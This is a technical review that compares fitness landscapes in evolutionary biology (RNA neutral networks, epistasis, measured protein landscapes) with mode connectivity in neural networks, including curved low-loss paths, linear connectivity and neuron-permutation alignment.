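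They folded 11,000 random sequences to see how many of the possible shapes this covers, and found 1,578 arrangements. Of these, 90.4% had already appeared among the mutants of transfer RNA. For four other shapes, with smaller samples, between 73% and 82% had. They conjecture that for any two common arrangements, some sequence that folds into one is a single mutation away from a sequence that folds into the other. They do not expect this to hold for exact shapes, and it is false for sequences of 25 bases containing only G and C.

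The sample came from all sequences with the transfer RNA shape, regardless of which network they were on. If there are about a million networks, a population confined to one would meet fewer new shapes than these figures suggest. Schaper and colleagues, who studied shorter sequences, found that networks with the same shape differ greatly in how many other shapes they touch. The shapes a population can evolve therefore depend partly on which network it starts on.

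There is experimental evidence that neutral mutations help a population adapt. Schaper and colleagues cite work by Hayden's group, who let a population of ribozymes (RNA molecules that act as enzymes) accumulate neutral mutations. The population then adapted much better to a new environment, and Hayden's group traced the improvement to variation that had built up neutrally. Simulations also suggest this. Populations of 3,000 molecules evolving toward the transfer RNA shape took about 400 units of time when sequences used all four RNA letters and 1,900 when they used only G and C, where neutral networks are less extensive. Two-letter sequences also have fewer possible mutants, so the size of the networks may not explain the whole difference.

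### When a path leads uphill

An accessible path is a series of single mutations in which no step lowers fitness. A path along which fitness drops but stays high enough for survival is viable but not accessible.

The smallest obstacle of this kind involves two mutations. In sign epistasis, a mutation that is good in one genotype is bad in another. In reciprocal sign epistasis, two mutations are each harmful alone but good together. Schaper and colleagues borrow an analogy from the geneticist Motoo Kimura, who compared such mutations to changing a lock and its key. If only one is changed, the key no longer works in the lock, but the new lock and key work together. The split between G–C and C–G pairs is the neutral version, where the double mutant is only as good as the original.

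A landscape with more than one peak must contain reciprocal sign epistasis. Suppose that no two genotypes have the same fitness, and pick any two peaks. Among all the mutational paths between them, take one whose least fit genotype is as fit as possible, and call that genotype c. It can't be either peak, because a peak is fitter than all its neighbours. So c lies between two fitter genotypes on the path, a and b, each one mutation away from it.

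Making both of these mutations in c gives a fourth genotype, d, which is also a neighbour of a and b. If d were fitter than c, the path could go through d and its lowest point would be higher, which contradicts the choice of path. So d is less fit than c. The genotypes a and b are therefore two mutations apart, and both intermediates are less fit than either of them, which is reciprocal sign epistasis. (If a and b differed from c at the same position, they would be neighbours, and the path could skip c.)

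Schaper and colleagues call reciprocal sign epistasis necessary but not sufficient, both for separate peaks and for separate neutral networks. In the three-locus example from the beginning of the report, the first two mutations show reciprocal sign epistasis, but mutating the third locus provides a way around it.

How common are accessible paths when fitness has no structure at all? In the random landscape with fitness between 0 and 1, suppose that a population starts at fitness x and that the best genotype differs from it at all n loci. The n mutations can occur in n! orders, and each order passes through n − 1 intermediates. All of these exceed x with probability (1 − x)^(n−1), and they are in increasing order with probability 1/(n − 1)!. The expected number of accessible direct paths is therefore

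n(1 − x)^(n−1).

With 1,000 loci, this drops below 1 when x is above about 0.007, so direct uphill paths to the peak exist only from genotypes with the very lowest fitness.

Detours change the answer a lot. Let mutations occur and later reverse, and put the best genotype at the typical distance of n/2. Loci where the start and the end differ must then mutate an odd number of times, and the others an even number. Adding up all such paths gives an expected number that grows or shrinks with n like

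[sinh(1 − x) cosh(1 − x)]^(n/2).

It grows only if x is below about 0.28. For four letters, the same count gives a limit of about 0.53. Above the limit there is almost certainly no accessible path to the best genotype, even though the viable genotypes may be very well connected. For two letters, mathematicians have proved that a path almost always exists below the limit. But a population that takes whichever uphill step comes first would usually stop at one of the many lower peaks instead.

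### Measured landscapes

Real fitness values have more structure than this, and several laboratories have measured enough of them to look for accessible paths directly. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian evolution can follow only very few mutational paths to fitter proteins*, studied an enzyme that protects bacteria from antibiotics. Five mutations together increase resistance to the antibiotic cefotaxime about 100,000-fold. The researchers built all 32 combinations and measured the resistance of each. Selection could not follow 102 of the 120 orders in which the five mutations could occur, and many of the other 18 were very unlikely.

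This result became known as evidence of how constrained evolution is. But by the formula for a random landscape, even a population starting from the worst genotype would have only 5 accessible orders on average, so 18 is more than expected by chance. The experiment also allowed only two variants at each position, which excluded most detours, such as changing a position to a third amino acid before the final one.

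Wu, Dai and colleagues (2016) included indirect routes in *Adaptation in protein fitness landscapes is facilitated by indirect paths*. They varied four positions of GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies, across all 20 amino acids. They then measured fitness, defined as how well a variant folds and binds, for the great majority of the 20^4 = 160,000 variants. Reciprocal sign epistasis blocked many direct paths, but populations could often get around the blockage by gaining a mutation and losing it again later.

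This is the bypass from the three-locus example, found in a real protein. In this kind of landscape, any change from one amino acid to another counts as a single step, but Maynard Smith's figures imply that the genetic code allows only about half of these changes in one mutation. Some of the detours would therefore need more mutations than steps.

Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues avoid this problem in *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (2023) by using DNA bases as the letters. They edited nine bases of the *E. coli* gene folA, whose enzyme is the target of the antibiotic trimethoprim. They measured how well bacteria carrying more than 260,000 of the 4^9 = 262,144 possible versions grew in the drug. The landscape had 514 peaks. A random landscape of this size, with 27 neighbours per genotype, would have about 9,400, so this one is rugged but much smoother than a random one.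 Fitness-increasing paths to the highest peaks were abundant. Many starting points could lead to several peaks, and which one a population reached depended largely on chance.

Two landscapes from 2024 are less encouraging. In *A highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor TetR*, Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner (2024) measured how strongly 17,765 short DNA sequences allow the protein TetR to switch off a gene. They found 2,092 peaks, few of them better than the natural sequence. They call the landscape navigable, although only about 20% of evolving populations reached a high peak in simulations. In *A combinatorially complete epistatic fitness landscape in an enzyme active site*, Johnston, Almhjell and colleagues (2024) varied four positions in the working part of an enzyme that makes the amino acid tryptophan. They found strong epistasis and many local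 peaks, which kept the usual methods of directed evolution from searching the landscape efficiently.

All of these experiments cover a small part of a much larger space. An accessible path within that part remains accessible in the full landscape, so measuring more positions can only add routes between the same genotypes. But a peak may have a fitter neighbour outside the measured part. Measurement error also tends to create false peaks, since a genotype whose fitness is overestimated can appear fitter than all its neighbours. For both reasons, measured landscapes probably look more rugged than they are. However, experimenters often choose positions that interact strongly or are known to matter, and the rest of the genome may behave differently.

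### How navigable landscapes are

In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) make the most general case for accessible paths. They studied computer models of RNA shapes, protein folding and the assembly of protein complexes, and gave each phenotype a random fitness. Even so, almost every phenotype had a path to the fittest one without a valley. They also simulated evolution between pairs of real RNA molecules and found that populations were likely to use such paths.

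The random landscape helps to explain this. In it, a genotype with 228 neighbours is a peak with probability 1/229. If whole phenotypes get random fitness values instead, a population can drift along its neutral network until it meets a better phenotype, so it is trapped only if every phenotype at the network's edge is worse. If the edge touches 5,881 other phenotypes, as in the transfer RNA sample, the probability of being trapped is 1/5,882. A confined population would touch fewer phenotypes, but its chance of being trapped would still be low if its network were large.

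The result is therefore compatible with the fragmented networks that Schaper, Johnston and Louis found eleven years earlier. To reach the best phenotype, a population needs to reach only one of its many networks, and it can get there through other phenotypes. It still could not move between networks of the best phenotype, because every route passes through a worse phenotype.

A stronger objection is to the assumption that all genotypes with the same phenotype are equally fit. Two RNA molecules can have the same shape but differ in stability or in how fast they react. As Østman noted, selection in a large population can act on very small differences in fitness. The level steps would then become slight rises and falls, and the falls would make some paths inaccessible. The measured protein landscapes avoid this assumption because each genotype has its own measured value. They show many more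 peaks than Greenbury and colleagues' models would suggest, but they cover too few positions to contain large neutral networks, so they don't settle the matter.

Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational complexity as an ultimate constraint on evolution*, constructed landscapes with no reciprocal sign epistasis. Each has a single peak, and an uphill path leads to it from every genotype. Yet a population that moves by one favourable mutation at a time can need a number of steps that grows exponentially with the number of loci. Nobody has shown that such landscapes are common in nature, but the construction proves that an uphill path from every genotype to the peak does not guarantee that evolution will reach the peak in a reasonable time.

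## Curved low-loss paths between trained networks

Biologists have measured the fitness of at most a few hundred thousand genotypes, all of them variants at a handful of positions. Neural networks are easier to study because a computer can calculate the loss at any setting of the weights. Researchers can therefore draw a path between two networks and check the loss point by point. In 2018, two groups independently found curved paths of low loss between networks that had the same architecture and training data but started from different random weights.

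The toy network with loss (vw − 1)² shows why such a path usually has to curve. Adding a second hidden neuron removes the barrier between its solutions (1, 1) and (−1, −1), but the loss along the straight line between them does not change. On that line, v₂ and w₂ stay at zero while v₁ and w₁ both equal 1 − 2t, so halfway along all four weights are zero and the loss is 1, as before. The linear barrier is therefore still 1, although a curved path now connects the solutions with a barrier of 0, and testing only straight lines would miss the effect of the extra neuron.

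### Bending a path until its loss is low

The simpler of the two methods comes from Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*. They trained two networks, A and B, and put a third point C midway between them. The path runs straight from A to C and then straight from C to B, so it starts as the straight line between A and B. Each step of the search picks a random place on the path, computes the loss there on a batch of examples, and moves C in the direction that lowers that loss. If the chosen place is halfway from A to C, its weights are (A + C)/2, and moving C shifts them by half as much. The search lowers the average loss along the path and leaves A and B unchanged. Garipov and colleagues also used a smooth curve given by (1 − t)²A + 2t(1 − t)C + t²B.

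The table gives their results for image classifiers. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes. VGG and ResNet are families of networks, and ResNets have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Each entry is the worst value at the endpoints, on the straight line, or on the smooth curve.

| Network and data | Training loss: ends | line | curve | Test error: ends | line | curve |
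|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.04 | 2.57 | 0.04 | 7.0% | 90% | 7.0% |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 | 5.7% | 80% | 6.2% |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.035 | 2.20 | 0.038 | 4.6% | 67% | 4.8% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 4.94 | 0.14 | 29.9% | 99% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.08 | 5.53 | 0.098 | 24.4% | 99% | 26.1% |

The highest loss on the straight line is about that of an untrained network, which is 2.3 on CIFAR-10 and 4.6 on CIFAR-100. The curve's training loss is never more than 0.02 above that of the worse endpoint. A small network that predicts the next word of a text behaved similarly. Its perplexity (the number of equally likely words that would be as hard to predict) was 79 at the endpoints, 616 at the worst point of the line and 84 at the worst point of the curve.

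The path with a single sharp bend did about as well on training loss. For the Wide ResNet, its training loss never exceeded 0.037, but its test error reached 10.4% at its worst point, more than double that of the endpoints. The search lowers training loss but does not constrain test error.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (Yao, Zhang and Tian, 2026) cites a paper by Tian and others reporting that the released code contains an error and is not guaranteed to produce a valid low-loss path. This could affect some of the figures in the table, but probably not the finding, because the second group used a different method.

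Draxler and colleagues adapted a technique from molecular physics. They placed a chain of points along the straight line between two trained networks and moved each one downhill, but only at right angles to the path. Otherwise, points near the top would slide toward the ends and leave no points on the highest stretch. After every step they spaced the points evenly again, and between rounds they added points wherever the loss between two neighbours was much higher than at the neighbours themselves. Finding one path took about as much computing as training the network once. They did this for ten networks of each architecture, and when the loss along a path was high, they looked for a detour through one of the other networks.

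For a DenseNet, an architecture with more skip connections than a ResNet, the average training loss on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.0008 at the endpoints to 0.0046 at the highest point of the path, and the test error rose from 5.6% to 6.0%. The endpoints were different networks. Among the deep architectures, the sets of images that two networks misclassified overlapped by at most 70%.

Low-loss paths are also not rare. Garipov and colleagues ran their search twice on the same two VGG networks with different random choices and found two different paths. The bends of these paths were 29.6 apart, while the endpoints were 50 apart. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later joined many independently trained networks through multidimensional low-loss regions built from simplexes, which generalize triangles to higher dimensions.

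### How low is low enough

Low loss along a whole path is a much stronger result than constant accuracy. Garipov and colleagues point out that for many networks, constant accuracy can always be achieved by rescaling the weights. Suppose a network has n layers of ReLU neurons, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged. Multiplying every weight by a positive number t, with a matching adjustment to the constant that each layer adds, multiplies the network's output by tⁿ. The class with the highest score stays the same, so accuracy does not change even as t shrinks almost to zero. A path can therefore shrink network A almost to nothing, cross the origin, where all weights are zero, and grow network B back. Accuracy never falls below that of the worse network except at the origin itself. But near the origin the scores become almost equal, so the loss climbs to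 about that of an untrained network.

Their paths also pass through networks that give different answers. Averaging networks' predictions helps only if the networks make different mistakes. For ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, averaging the two endpoints' predictions gave an error of 22.0%, and averaging those of 50 networks along the path gave 21.03%, about the same as three independently trained networks (21.01%). So the path contains more than reparameterized copies of the endpoints, although this does not show whether its networks reach their answers by different mechanisms.

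How flat the paths seem depends on what their loss is compared with. Draxler and colleagues call the barriers almost negligible in deep networks, which is fair in comparison with an untrained network. Yet for one DenseNet on CIFAR-100, the training loss rises eightfold along the path, from 0.010 to 0.081. They consider this ratio hard to interpret, since it can become huge when the endpoint loss is close to zero. Comparing the path with the course of training is more informative. The loss of a larger DenseNet on CIFAR-100 first fell below the highest loss on the path at epoch 205 of 266 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and that of ResNet-56 at epoch 71 of 136. To follow these paths, the networks would have to lose the progress made in about the last quarter and the last half of their training, respectively, and then regain it.

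Their claim that barriers vanish as networks grow also needs qualifying. The highest loss on the path is lower in deeper networks, but so is the loss at the endpoints. The barrier is the difference between the two, and on CIFAR-100 it rises from 0.07 in an 8-layer ResNet to 0.26 in a 56-layer one. Widening a network with one convolutional layer from 12 to 96 channels cut the barrier from 0.095 to 0.058 on CIFAR-10 but barely changed it on CIFAR-100. All of these barriers are upper bounds, so a better search for paths might remove part of the pattern. Garipov and colleagues varied the size of one network on a single task and found that the barrier shrank steadily as the network grew.

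### Spare neurons

Such paths may exist because large networks have more neurons than they need. Draxler and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that reports whether exactly one of two inputs is on. Two hidden neurons are enough. Swapping them gives an equally good network, but any path between the two arrangements passes through networks that misclassify at least one input. With a third neuron, there is a path without any errors. The third neuron takes over the second's role while the second moves into the first's. The first then takes over the second's old role, and the third is no longer needed.

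The general argument uses two facts about a network with one hidden layer. If a neuron's output weight is zero, its input weights can change without affecting the network's output. If only the output weights change, the loss along a straight line never exceeds the higher of its values at the two ends, because the output is linear in these weights and the usual loss functions are convex. Suppose that solutions A and B each use only half of the hidden neurons. Starting from A, one can change the input weights of the idle half to those of B's neurons, then move the output weights in a straight line from A's to B's. The loss never exceeds that of the worse endpoint. A's old neurons are now idle, and one can use them to move B's neurons into the positions they have in B.

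Trained networks generally use all their neurons, so removing half of them may raise the loss. Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, call a solution dropout-stable if one can remove some half of the neurons in each layer, and scale up the rest, without raising the loss by more than a small amount ε. (Dropout is a training method that switches off random neurons.) They prove that a path connects any two dropout-stable solutions, with loss never more than ε above that of the worse endpoint. The path from A to B first removes half of A's neurons, then makes the exchange described above, and finally restores B's missing half. In deeper networks the neurons have to be removed layer by layer, so the number of straight pieces grows with depth.

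Under the stronger assumption that random noise added at one layer has little effect on all later layers, a path of ten straight pieces is enough at any depth. The bound on the extra loss is then inversely proportional to the square root of the narrowest layer's width, other things being equal, so a network 100 times wider has a bound 10 times smaller.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested whether real networks meet these conditions. Small convolutional networks with 32 filters per layer, trained to recognise handwritten digits, were fairly dropout-stable even when trained without dropout. They also used their recipe to construct a path between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout on CIFAR-10. The loss stayed fairly low along this path, while on the straight line between the networks it reached 2.34 and accuracy fell to 10%, which is chance level. When VGG-11 was trained without dropout,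 most layers behaved just as well, but the first few did not. The theorem therefore covers some ordinary networks only approximately.

Other proofs need no assumption about which solution training finds, but they require extremely wide networks. Freeman and Bruna showed in 2016, before anyone had found these paths in deep networks, that the solutions of a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer are approximately connected. According to Kuditipudi and colleagues, keeping the loss low along the path takes a number of neurons exponential in the number of inputs, and a CIFAR image has 3,072 inputs. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a later series of results by Nguyen about sublevel sets. A sublevel set contains all weight settings whose loss is at most a given value. If it is in one piece for every value, any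 two settings are joined by a path on which the loss never exceeds that of the worse endpoint, so the barrier between them is zero. Nguyen proved that this holds in certain networks whose layers narrow toward the output, if the first hidden layer has at least one more neuron than there are training examples. For the 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a standard benchmark, the first layer would need more than 1.2 million neurons, whereas Draxler and colleagues put the usual width at dozens or hundreds.

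Width alone does not guarantee connection either. For any number of hidden neurons, Kuditipudi and colleagues construct a dataset that a network with two hidden neurons fits perfectly, but for which the larger network has perfect solutions that no zero-loss path connects. This is consistent with Nguyen's theorem, because they choose the dataset to suit the width, whereas Nguyen fixes the number of examples first and then requires more neurons than examples. The 2018 findings therefore cannot hold for all solutions in all networks. They are about solutions that gradient-based training reaches on natural data.

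### Symmetry

Zhao and colleagues start from symmetries, which are changes to the weights that leave the network's output the same for every input. In the toy network with one hidden neuron, multiplying v by any nonzero number g and dividing w by g is a symmetry. As g varies over the positive numbers, the weights trace the branch of the curve vw = 1 that contains the starting point, so the symmetry gives an explicit formula for a zero-loss path. Only a negative g leads to the other branch, and g cannot go from positive to negative without passing through zero, where 1/g doesn't exist.

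The same reasoning gives the number of separate pieces of the solution set in a larger linear network, whose output is the input multiplied by one weight matrix after another. Suppose all the matrices are h × h and the data determine their product to be some invertible matrix. Then every factor must also be invertible, so its determinant is never zero and cannot change sign along a zero-loss path. With two layers this gives two pieces. Each further layer doubles the number, so l layers give 2^(l−1) pieces, or 512 for ten layers, regardless of h.

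This is consistent with the argument about spare neurons, because these networks have none. The input, the output and every hidden layer have the same size h, so the network needs every hidden neuron, however large h is. In the two-layer case, adding one hidden neuron would merge the two pieces, as adding the second neuron does in the toy network.

Exchanging two neurons in a layer also changes the sign of a determinant. Zhao and colleagues use this to prove that, for h of at least 2, a zero-loss path connects any solution to some copy of any other solution with its neurons reordered. The reordered copy computes the same function, so for many purposes the pieces of the solution set are not very different.

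Skip connections can also reduce the number of pieces. In a network with three single-number weights, an input and target of 1, and no skip connection, the loss is zero when w₃w₂w₁ = 1. The other two weights determine w₃, and neither can be zero, so there is one piece for each of the four quadrants of the (w₁, w₂) plane. A skip connection around the first two weights changes the condition to w₃(w₂w₁ + 1) = 1, which rules out only the points where w₁w₂ = −1. These points form a curve with two branches that divides the plane into three regions, so there are three pieces. Zhao and colleagues suggest this might help explain why ResNets train so well, though they proved the reduction only for this one-dimensional case.

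The loss on a straight line between two solutions can be arbitrarily high, even when both are in the same connected piece of the solution set. In the toy network, the points (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both have zero loss and lie on the same branch of vw = 1. Midway between them, both weights are 5.05 and the loss is about 600.

Symmetry is unlikely to be the whole explanation in practical networks. It only relates networks that compute the same function. All perfect solutions of these linear networks do, but Draxler and colleagues' endpoints misclassified different images, so no symmetry can turn one into the other. Nonlinear networks also have fewer known symmetries, and Zhao and colleagues name finding the complete set as an open problem for many architectures. Their theory does give an exact account of how solutions can be disconnected, including a case where they stay disconnected however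 wide the network is.

### Different optimizers

Most of this work used SGD on image classifiers, while developers usually train language models with other optimizers (rules for turning gradients into weight changes). Garipov and colleagues mention an early follow-up in which Gotmare's group connected networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes and learning rates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues did so for language models in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026). They trained versions of GPT-2 with about 30 million weights on five text collections, using either AdamW, the standard choice, or the newer Muon.

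Before looking for a path, Zhang and colleagues reordered and rotated the second model's internal parts to match those of the first, without changing what it computes. On the straight line between the aligned models, the loss on held-out text still rose by 0.18 to 0.45. On a path with one trained bend, as in Garipov and colleagues' method, it rose by only 0.01 to 0.06. Zhang and colleagues measured the rise from a weighted average of the two endpoint losses, which is never higher than the worse endpoint's loss, so these figures can only overstate the barrier along the path. The path leads to a rearranged copy of the second model, so the results don't show how high the barrier to the original copy is.

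They also connected a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon by a low-loss path. Each model had about 50 million weights. The loss was 3.51 at the AdamW end and 3.48 at the Muon end, and the highest loss they list in between was 3.55. The two optimizers produce recognisably different weights because Muon spreads a layer's effect more evenly over many directions. A measure of this evenness rose steadily from 61 at the AdamW end to 140 at the Muon end, and neither optimizer usually produces models like those in the middle.

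The theory behind this covers only networks with one hidden layer. AdamW tends toward solutions in which the largest single weight is small, and Muon toward solutions in which the weight matrix cannot stretch any input very much. Zhang and colleagues prove that the perfect solutions satisfying either constraint form a connected set if the network is wide enough. For Muon, a sufficient width is four times the number of on-off patterns that a ReLU neuron can show across the training examples. With 1,000 examples and two inputs there are about 2,000 patterns, so about 8,000 neurons are enough, but the number of patterns grows quickly with the number of inputs.

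In a narrow network, two optimizers can reach solutions that no low-loss path connects. Zhang and colleagues use a network with two hidden neurons and training examples that come in opposite pairs, x and −x, all with nonzero targets. A ReLU neuron can respond to x or to −x but not to both, so a perfect solution must assign one neuron to each. To reverse the assignment for some pair, a neuron has to pass through a point where it responds to neither example. The other neuron responds to at most one of them, so the network outputs zero for at least one example with a nonzero target. Zhang and colleagues choose the data so that AdamW and Muon reach different assignments, and prove that every path between the two solutions has a loss of at least 1/2 somewhere. Two extra neurons would be enough to remove this barrier, because they could take on the second solution's weights while the first solution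 was still producing the output.

### Image generators and matching captions

Yao and colleagues looked for paths in two other kinds of model: a diffusion model, which generates pictures of flowers by removing noise step by step, and NanoCLIP, which learns to match photographs to captions. They describe their work as the first beyond classifiers, which is true only if predicting the next word counts as classification.

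The method moves one network toward the other in small steps. Each step shifts some of the layers toward the target, rescales them because averaging unrelated weights makes them too small, and then trains the network until its loss is low again. The order in which it moves the layers matters. The method worked from the outermost layers inward in the diffusion model and alternated between the image and text parts in NanoCLIP. One path took 59 hours of computing and the other 77.

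| Highest value on the path | Yao and colleagues | Elastic band |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model, training loss | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Diffusion model, test loss | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| NanoCLIP, training loss | 0.09 | 6.69 |

If Yao and colleagues had tried only Draxler and colleagues' elastic band method, they might have concluded that a high barrier separates the two NanoCLIP models. The failure came from the search, which is a reason to distrust other reports of barriers that rest on one method.

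Yao and colleagues tested only one pair of networks for each kind of model. Their paths also end a short distance from the target in some layers. They checked the straight line from a late point on the diffusion path to the target, and the training loss there reached 0.038, slightly above the maximum of 0.034 they report up to that point.

A more serious qualification is that the diffusion model's test loss reached 0.15 along the path, compared with about 0.04 at the end. Yao and colleagues also generated 1,000 pictures from each of 41 networks along the path, and by a standard measure of image quality, the pictures from networks in the middle were generally worse than those from the endpoints. The training loss was about the same throughout, so a path can keep the training loss low while other measures, even closely related ones, get worse.

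### Finding a path and following it

In all of these searches, the researchers already had both endpoints. Garipov and colleagues trained the bend of a path whose ends were fixed, and Yao and colleagues pulled the weights at every step toward a known target, which ordinary training does not have. Kuditipudi and colleagues warn that connected solutions imply only that a local search is unlikely to get completely stuck, not that it can find the best solution efficiently.

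An experiment by Garipov and colleagues comes closer to showing what SGD does by itself. They took a nearly finished ResNet-164 on CIFAR-100, raised and lowered the step size in four-epoch cycles, and saved the network whenever the step size was lowest. The weights moved a distance of about 7 between consecutive saved networks, and the loss stayed low on the straight lines between them. Two networks from the same run gave different answers on 14.6% of test images, compared with 20.0% for two independently trained networks, so SGD had changed the network's behaviour considerably without a target to move toward. But the test error rose whenever the step size was large, so the network repeatedly left the low-loss region and returned rather than drifting along a level path.

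## Straight low-loss paths and the reordering of neurons

One can measure the loss along a straight line directly, whereas finding a curved path takes a search that can fail. The straight line is also the stricter test, because two networks can have a low-loss curve between them and still have a high linear barrier, as Garipov's and Draxler's networks did. If the loss stays low along the line, the average of the two networks' weights is also a working network, so one can merge the two models without further training.

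Papers measure linear barriers against different baselines. This report subtracts the loss of the worse endpoint, while many papers subtract the mean of the two endpoint losses, and others subtract the linear interpolation between the two at each point. Suppose A has a loss of 0.2, B has a loss of 0.6, and the loss rises linearly from A to B. The barrier is zero against the worse endpoint and against the interpolation, but 0.2 against the mean. Subtracting the mean always gives a higher barrier than subtracting the worse endpoint, by half the gap between the endpoint losses, and subtracting the interpolation never gives a lower one. The published figures below can therefore overstate the linear barrier as defined here but can't understate it. The difference is small when the endpoints have similar losses.

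### Copying a network partway through training

Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, tested how much training two networks must share before the error stays nearly constant along the straight line between their weights. They trained an image classifier for k steps, made two copies, and trained both to the end with different random data orders and image distortions. They measured the error rate at 30 points on the line between the copies and averaged the results over three sets of starting weights, with three runs for each. They counted the copies as connected if the error rose less than 2 percentage points above the mean error of the endpoints.

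With k = 0, the copies have identical starting weights and differ only in the randomness of training. Even so, only the smallest network, which had 266,000 weights and recognised handwritten digits, passed the test. For the others, the error on the line rose to the level of random guessing. The barrier vanished when the copies shared a little more training:

| Network and data | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
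|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3, ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These figures are for test error. On training error, ResNet-50 needed longer, and Inception-v3 did not pass at any k that they tried.

Copies made later also have less time to drift apart, which could explain the result by itself. To check this, Frankle and colleagues trained every CIFAR-10 copy for the full length whatever the value of k, restarting the step-size schedule each time. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the early steps have an effect that lasts through another full training run.

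The toy network with loss (vw − 1)² shows how this can happen. At v = w = 0 the gradient is zero, and a little noise determines whether training goes to (1, 1) or to (−1, −1). Halfway between these solutions the loss is 1. If one copies the network only after it has reached (0.3, 0.3), ordinary noise no longer changes the signs of v and w, and both copies end on the same branch of the curve vw = 1. Copies that end at about (1.1, 0.91) and (0.91, 1.1) have a loss below 0.0001 at their midpoint.

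Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024) propose a similar account of real networks in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*. They picture training as descending a mountainside with ridges at many heights. Copies that separate near the top can go down on opposite sides of a high ridge, while copies that separate further down are already on the same side of it, so only lower ridges can come between them.

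They tested this by copying a ResNet-20 at different points in its 160 epochs of training on CIFAR-10 and measuring the error along the line between the copies as they trained. When they copied it at the start, a wide region of high error separated the copies throughout training. When they copied it after one or two epochs, the copies at first seemed to descend together, but a lower ridge of error appeared between them within 10 to 20 epochs and remained until the end. After 15 epochs of shared training, only a small rise in error separated them.

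Singh and colleagues also derive an estimate of the barrier's height. Suppose that the copies are a distance D apart and that the loss near each of them curves upward along the line with second derivative c. Halfway along, the loss has risen by about ½c(D/2)², or

cD²/8.

Copies twice as far apart therefore have four times the barrier if the curvature is the same, and distance in a flat direction adds nothing to the barrier. The estimates came reasonably close to the measured barriers for ResNet-20. However, the formula assumes that the curvature at the ends continues to the middle. In a one-variable example from Singh and colleagues, with loss (θ + 1)²(θ − 1)², the minima are 2 apart and the curvature at each is 8, so the formula gives a barrier of 4, but the true barrier is 1. The formula is more accurate for copies that are close together. The mountainside picture describes which copies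 become separated, but doesn't explain why the ridges should get lower as training proceeds.

### Reordering neurons

The straight line between two networks trained from different random weights usually crosses a region of higher loss, partly because networks can compute the same function with their neurons in a different order. Take the toy network with two hidden neurons and loss (v₁w₁ + v₂w₂ − 1)², and write its weights as (v₁, w₁; v₂, w₂). The settings (1, 1; 0, 0) and (0, 0; 1, 1) compute the same function, but a different neuron produces the output in each. At the midpoint all four weights are ½, the sum of the products is ½, and the loss is 0.25. The last section's curved path joins the two settings at zero loss. A simpler remedy is to swap the two neurons of the second network, which makes it identical to the first and removes the barrier.

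Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the function the network computes. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer of h neurons has h! possible orders. For a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about 10^3498 equivalent arrangements. Nothing makes two separate training runs put similar neurons in the same positions, so averaging their weights mixes neurons with different roles.

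Entezari, Sedghi, Saukh and Neyshabur conjectured in 2021 that this accounts for the linear barriers between networks trained with SGD. If they are right, the neurons of most such networks can be reordered so that the line between any two of the networks has no barrier.

This claim is demanding because it covers any two networks. Even if B and C are each reordered to match A, the line between B and C can still have a barrier. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the claim and gives evidence for an intermediate one, in which a single reordering connects two training runs at every corresponding step. It conjectures that the strong version holds for sufficiently wide networks.

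According to Ainsworth and colleagues, Entezari's group supported the conjecture by showing that a statistical test could not distinguish the barriers between independently trained networks from those between a network and randomly reordered copies of itself. Ainsworth and colleagues object that the same result could occur if the networks belonged to several unrelated families, with barriers both within and between them. Finding a reordering that removes the barrier would be better evidence.

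### Git Re-Basin

Ainsworth and colleagues developed three ways to look for such a reordering. The one that needs the least computation pairs neurons with similar incoming and outgoing weights. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing for a single layer, but finding the best pairing for all layers at once is computationally intractable in general. The method therefore improves one layer at a time, keeping the others fixed, until the pairings stop changing. This takes seconds to minutes and requires no data. Of the other two methods, one pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs, and the other adjusts the pairing directly to lower the loss at the midpoint.

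On handwritten digits, all three methods removed the barrier between small networks. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 of standard width still had a barrier after reordering, but widening the network lowered it to zero. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), a study of networks aligned this way, puts the necessary width at 16 to 32 times the standard. For two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, reordering lowered the barrier by 67%. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect that wider networks would remove the rest, but did not test this on ImageNet.

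Width helps linear connectivity a lot, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) argues that the widening itself may matter more than the increase in the number of permutations, which could make a good match between neurons easier to find.

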